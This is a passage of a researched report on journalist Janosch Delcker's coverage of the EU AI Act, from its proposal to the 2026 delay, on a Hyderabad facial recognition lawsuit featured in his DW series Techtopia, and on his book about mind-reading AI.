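The Commission first invited comments until 19 May 2020, then extended the deadline to 14 June. In conclusions of 21 October 2020, national governments asked for action on AI systems that were opaque, complex, biased or unpredictable, as the Commission later recounted in its proposal. Heads of state and government had also called for a clear decision on which uses were high-risk.

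Mayer Brown had expected a proposal in the last quarter of 2020, when Delcker was still at Politico. It came in April 2021, after he had moved to Deutsche Welle. It is unclear which articles he wrote about the consultation before he left Politico.

Politico obtained the draft law shortly before publication, but without Delcker's involvement. Patrick Breyer's *Majority of Respondents to European Poll and Greens/EFA Call on Commission*, a statement on the German MEP's website, credited the leak to Politico on 20 April, the day before the official announcement. The same day, Bonefeld-Dahl (2021), head of the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, put "What is high risk?" first in *Seven questions to ask when looking at the EU's new AI regulation*. She welcomed a risk-based approach because she did not want the law to duplicate existing protections in particular sectors.

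In a second thread that day, Delcker questioned the expected headline that Europe was getting tough on AI and said he had reported every step on the way to the proposal. That plausibly describes his beat, but other outlets had the main exclusives. Euractiv broke the story of the possible facial recognition ban, and his former newsroom obtained the draft law.

### How tough was the proposal?

The Commission abandoned the two-part test. Under its proposal, AI would be high-risk if it was a safety component of certain products already subject to safety law, such as medical devices, or if its use appeared on a list. The list included hiring, border control, law enforcement and the courts. A developer could look up the intended use without first asking whether the whole sector was risky.

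The proposal set transparency rules for certain systems below the high-risk category, including AI that interacts with people, recognises emotions, or generates or manipulates content, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021). Above that category, it added outright bans, which the white paper had lacked, making it clearly tougher on this point than the plan Delcker had called tough in 2020. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission publishes proposal for regulating AI*, the Commission wanted to prohibit social scoring by governments and AI that manipulates people against their free will.

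Facial recognition is more complicated. The Commission proposed to ban the police from using remote biometric identification in public spaces in real time, unless it was strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- to search for specific potential victims of crime, such as missing children;
- to prevent a terrorist attack or another substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or safety;
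- to find, identify or prosecute someone suspected of a serious crime.

Unlike the moratorium in the December 2019 draft, this ban would not expire after a few years, but it was much narrower. The moratorium would have covered private companies too, while the new ban did not apply to a shop that scanned its customers or to police officers who searched recorded footage later. The exceptions would also weaken the ban in practice. A system has to scan everybody who walks past to find one suspect in a crowd, so a police force that wants to rely on the third exception needs to have cameras and a database in place beforehand, which is the infrastructure the EDPS had worried about.

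The proposal's enforcement rules best support Delcker's scepticism. In the white paper, the Commission had suggested that independent bodies could test high-risk systems. Under the proposal, most providers of stand-alone high-risk AI would check their own compliance, using technical standards written by private standards bodies. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, in a paper quoted in Minimize Regret's blog post *Demystifying the Draft EU AI Act* (2024), concluded that the high-risk regime "looks impressive at first glance" but that providers would "quietly self-assess". They also expected the standards bodies, which had no experience with fundamental rights, to do the real rule-making.

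Others thought the headline was accurate and regretted that it was. Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, told Fortune (2021) that the proposal was "a damaging blow" to the EU's hopes of leading in AI and would leave Europe even further behind the United States and China. Fortune noted that several large American technology companies indirectly fund the think tank. AlgorithmWatch, by contrast, was slightly more positive than it had been about the white paper, and called the proposal "a major step with major gaps". Access Now, a digital rights group, saw only "minimal steps". Both verdicts appear in the European AI Fund's *The EU AI Regulation*, a collection of responses from organisations the fund supports.

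### What became law, and when it applies

The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 kept the proposal's basic structure, and its duties for high-risk AI resemble those in the February 2020 white paper. The biggest addition was a set of rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. These models had become too prominent to ignore during the negotiations and did not fit a law that classified AI by its intended use, according to an analysis from Fudan University.

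The bans took effect on 2 February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2025. Most of the remaining rules were due on 2 August 2026, but on 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the law and postpone the high-risk rules. According to Gstrein's *The EU AI Act* (2026), public authorities had not delivered the guidance and standards on time, and European companies were worried about the economy.

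Gstrein thought the amendment lacked any vision of what the law was for. He accepted that less paperwork would save companies money but argued that weaker safeguards would not by themselves produce innovation, because Europe mainly lacked investment and infrastructure. The European Parliament voted 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, for a delay to fixed later dates, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026. Newman (2026), in *Deal over EU's AI omnibus package represents political victory for business*, interpreted it as a win for companies that wanted fewer regulatory burdens.

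The Council gave the amendment its final approval on 29 June 2026. The amendment delayed the rules for high-risk systems and added a ban on AI practices that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, sixteen months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products. Recruitment software, which in February 2020 the Commission had wanted to treat as high-risk in every sector, will have to meet them from December 2027.

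## 2021 to 2026: Deutsche Welle, a book and a return to Politico

Delcker's job at Deutsche Welle (DW) was broader than his previous one at Politico. As chief technology correspondent from 2021 to 2025, he covered the regulation of technology and its effects on democracy, according to DW, and anchored documentaries on AI from around the world, according to re:publica. After writing at Politico about rules that did not exist yet, for readers who might have to follow them, he could now also report on people who had already encountered the technology on the street.

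### Techtopia

The best-documented example is Techtopia, a four-part video series that explains digital policy in the style of a true crime show. Each episode covers one subject in one country, such as big data in India or predictive policing (the use of data to forecast crime) in the Netherlands. According to DW, Delcker reported and wrote the series and presented the English version. DW also released it in Hindi and Spanish. The series was aimed at city dwellers aged 20 to 35, a different audience from the companies that subscribed to Politico Pro. Delcker wanted to show viewers that "we are not talking about science-fiction here".

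The Indian episode, *Is India building up a big data surveillance apparatus* (Delcker, 2022), came out in July 2022 and lasts about 21 and a half minutes. Around half is about S.Q. Masood, an activist from Hyderabad in southern India. Between the parts of Masood's story, Delcker explains how machine learning makes surveillance more powerful, asks whether the problem is confined to China, and considers whether data protection law can help. He also looks at Estonia as a model of digital government and at the dangers of combining databases.

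Kerstin Hilt, a senior editor at DW, said the team had tried to keep the series balanced and chose its name because technology can lead to either a dystopia or a utopia. The Indian episode spends just under three minutes on how "smart cities" can use data for good, and much more on the dangers. That is defensible in a story about one man and the police, but it makes the episode depend heavily on whether his suspicions were right.

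### What happened to S.Q. Masood

Masood was on his way home from the office in May 2021, during a Covid-19 lockdown, when police officers stopped him and told him to pull down his mask. He refused, but one of them photographed him anyway, and they gave no reason, according to his court petition, which The News Minute's *No mass surveillance using facial recognition in Hyderabad, top cop tells HC* summarises.

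He was probably not the only one. Amnesty International's campaign page *Ban The Scan Hyderabad* describes videos from the same month that appear to show Hyderabad police asking people to take off their masks and capturing their faces on a tablet. Amnesty and two other rights groups suspected the tablets contained facial recognition software, which compares a new picture of a face with stored ones to find a match.

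Masood feared that the police had stored his picture. He told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that he didn't know where they kept it, whom they would share it with or "what category" they would put him in. He thought officers might stop him again just because he was in a database. He also worried that the software might match him with the wrong person, and said he could then face harassment as a Muslim who had worked with minority groups that the police often target. *In India's surveillance hotspot, facial recognition taken to court*, an article from Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, quotes him on this.

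His larger suspicion was that the police had connected the software to Hyderabad's surveillance cameras. That would let them search the footage for anyone whose face they had on file and find out where that person had been without ever stopping them, whereas an officer using the software on its own has to obtain a picture of somebody before checking it.

Masood sent the city's police chief a legal notice. When he got no reply, he sued in December 2021 with the support of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group. According to Context, it was the first case of its kind in India. The High Court of Telangana, whose capital is Hyderabad, told the government to respond.

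Masood's main argument rests on Puttaswamy, the Supreme Court case that made privacy a fundamental right in India. According to JURIST's *India court directs government to reply to policing and facial recognition technology* (2022), the state may restrict privacy only if a law allows the restriction, the aim is legitimate, the restriction is proportionate to that aim, and there are procedural safeguards. Masood argued that the police had not met these conditions, and in particular that no law backed their use of facial recognition.

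### The police's answer

C.V. Anand, Hyderabad's police commissioner, denied the allegations in an affidavit reviewed by MediaNama (2023), an Indian site on technology policy. He called facial recognition a "standalone tool" and said the camera network was entirely separate. Officers used facial recognition through a mobile app called TSCOP, which compared a suspect's face with pictures of offenders, wanted people and missing people in a national police database.

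Anand defined suspects broadly, including people "moving under suspicious circumstances" and people "likely to be involved in a crime", which gives officers plenty of room to decide whom to photograph. He also defended the mask checks as enforcement of Covid rules. The police station Masood complained about had booked 44 people for breaking the mask rule, and Anand pointed out that Masood was not one of them. If so, it is even less clear why an officer needed his picture, and this doesn't explain where the picture went.

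The legal basis was also weak. Anand cited a general power to prevent serious offences, a 1920 law on taking the details of prisoners, and a 2022 law that he said allowed the police to collect convicts' data. Masood was not a convict, and the 2022 law could not have authorised a photograph taken in May 2021. The general power is the best of the three, but if it covers facial recognition, it could cover almost any new police method, and Puttaswamy's requirement of a law would mean very little.

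Evidence from the Hyderabad police's own headquarters counts against their account of the cameras. The police gave the Associated Press access to their operations in 2022, and Jain (2022), in *Police in India are using facial recognition software to enforce COVID restrictions*, reported that the command centre could pair images with facial recognition software to scan camera footage. This is hard to reconcile with the cameras and the software being separate systems, unless Anand meant only that the cameras do not feed the software automatically. Even then, an officer could combine the two just as effectively, though more slowly, by copying a face from a recording into the app.

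It is unclear whether the police could track people across the whole city. Masood learned through a freedom of information request that Hyderabad had 10,597 cameras, of which 4,402 did not work. Amnesty reports that the command centre can handle up to 600,000. Together, these figures suggest that the police had built for far more surveillance than the city's own cameras were providing. Masood's suspicion about the link was reasonable, but he hadn't proved it.

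### An unresolved case

It is unclear whether the High Court has ruled on Masood's petition. In August 2026, India's Supreme Court agreed to hear a similar challenge from A.A. Rahim, a member of the upper house of parliament, together with earlier petitions on the subject. Rahim alleges that Delhi's police used cameras, drones and a mobile control vehicle to scan the faces of people at a student protest, according to The Pioneer's *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest* (2026).

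Rahim also relies on Puttaswamy and argues that the 2022 law Anand cited does not authorise biometric surveillance of people at a protest. According to his petition, the Delhi police had previously said they would use facial recognition only to trace missing people and identify the dead. If that is right, the technology has spread as the European Data Protection Supervisor warned in 2020. Rahim wants people to be able to see the data the police hold on them and ask for its deletion, which would have answered most of Masood's questions.

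*Made in Spain* (Schmidt, Aggarwal and Carrascón, 2026) found that a Spanish company, Herta Security, supplies much of the facial recognition software that India is now introducing from Delhi to Jaipur. The AI Act limits how police in the EU may use such systems, but it does not stop European companies from selling them to police in India.

The ban the Commission proposed in April 2021 would probably not have covered what happened to Masood, even if it had happened in the EU, because the officer photographed him at close range. His complaint under the ban would have been stronger if he could have shown that the cameras were scanning passers-by.

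### Europe in the AI race

DW also made a film about Europe's attempt to catch up with the United States and China in AI. According to its description on TheTVDB, a television database, the film is about whether the EU's "ethics-first approach" will become a competitive advantage or set Europe even further back. Politico was already covering this question in 2018 and 2019, and it would have been an obvious subject for Delcker. But the description lists no presenter or interviewees, so his involvement is unconfirmed.

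### Der Gedanken-Code

The Munich publisher C.H. Beck published Delcker's first book, *Der Gedanken-Code* ("The Mind Code"), on 19 September 2024. He had researched it for five years, so he must have begun around the time he was covering the EU's ethics guidelines. His research took him from Berlin to southern India and Patagonia, and he interviewed dozens of people, including some at the laboratories and companies developing the technology it covers.

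The book is about what Delcker calls "mind-reading AI", which he defines as technology on the border between AI and neurotechnology that is getting better at analysing people's thoughts and feelings. Neurotechnology means devices that measure or influence the nervous system. Delcker expects mind-reading AI to reach many areas of life soon and complains that the companies involved say little about it.

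Delcker thinks the technology could transform mental health care and help patients whose conditions have so far been untreatable, according to *#rp25 speaker Janosch Delcker*, re:publica's announcement of a talk he gave at the Berlin conference in 2025. He also fears abuses ranging from the manipulation of opinions to "forms of mind control".

The label "mind-reading" covers several tasks. One is to decode words that a person is silently forming. Another is to infer an emotion from signals such as a face, a voice or brain activity. A third is to change what somebody thinks, which is not reading at all. Progress on one does not necessarily mean progress on the others.

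Research on silent speech supports part of Delcker's case. A team led by Kunz implanted microelectrodes in the motor cortex, the brain area that controls movement, and used AI to decode the recorded activity. According to *Wer im Glashaus denkt …*, an article on DocCheck, a German website for medical professionals, thinking words produced a pattern of activity there similar to speaking them, but weaker. People with severe speech and movement disorders could therefore communicate without the effort of trying to speak.

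The same experiment also showed why Delcker is worried about privacy. The system was meant for medical use, but it picked up inner speech that people had not intended to communicate, such as numbers they were counting silently. The researchers then built in a safeguard.

But the electrodes have to be surgically implanted, so nobody can use this method on a passer-by as the Hyderabad police used a camera. The team also decoded only words, which is much narrower than finding out what a person believes or wants. The experiment therefore does not show that companies will soon be able to read anybody's mind. It does not support the idea of mind control either, because the electrodes only recorded brain activity. Delcker's claim about unintended disclosure is convincing for people with implants, but his most alarming claim would need a different kind of evidence.

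### What he wants done about it

In his announcement of the book, Delcker asks which rules the technology needs but doesn't list any. In the programme entry for his half-hour talk at re:publica on 27 May 2025, Delcker (2025), *Mind-reading AI*, he promised to explain what governments must do to protect people's thoughts and to give everyone tips on staying in control. The entry doesn't set out a specific law or ban either.

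Governments could build on existing and proposed rules. The Commission's 2021 proposal dealt with manipulative AI and emotion recognition, and its high-risk rules could have covered parts of a brain implant. By Nemitz's reasoning, the GDPR would also apply to brain signals if they can be traced to a person. A new law would be most useful where these rules leave gaps, for example if a company sells a headband for relaxation and then uses the recordings for something else.

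Individual tips can help with a product that people choose to buy, but they are less useful when somebody else makes the choice. Masood, for example, objected to the photograph, but the officer took it anyway.

In both the Hyderabad episode and the book, Delcker describes risks from people who use AI to watch or manipulate others, rather than from AI that escapes human control. His examples are a police force and companies working "behind closed doors". This focus fits his background in politics, and it means his proposed remedies are likely to concern who may use a system and for what purpose, as the AI Act's do.

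### A return to Politico?

Delcker left DW in 2025, and whether he has since returned to Politico as an editor is unconfirmed. Politico's German edition created a job that would suit him. Its owner, Axel Springer, advertised in *Editor Pro-Newsletter* for someone to build and edit a new German-language Pro newsletter on technology, but the advertisement doesn't show who got the post.

The newsletter was to appear daily and cover technology in general, so AI would be one of several subjects. Its editor would plan the topics, follow current developments and work closely with other departments.
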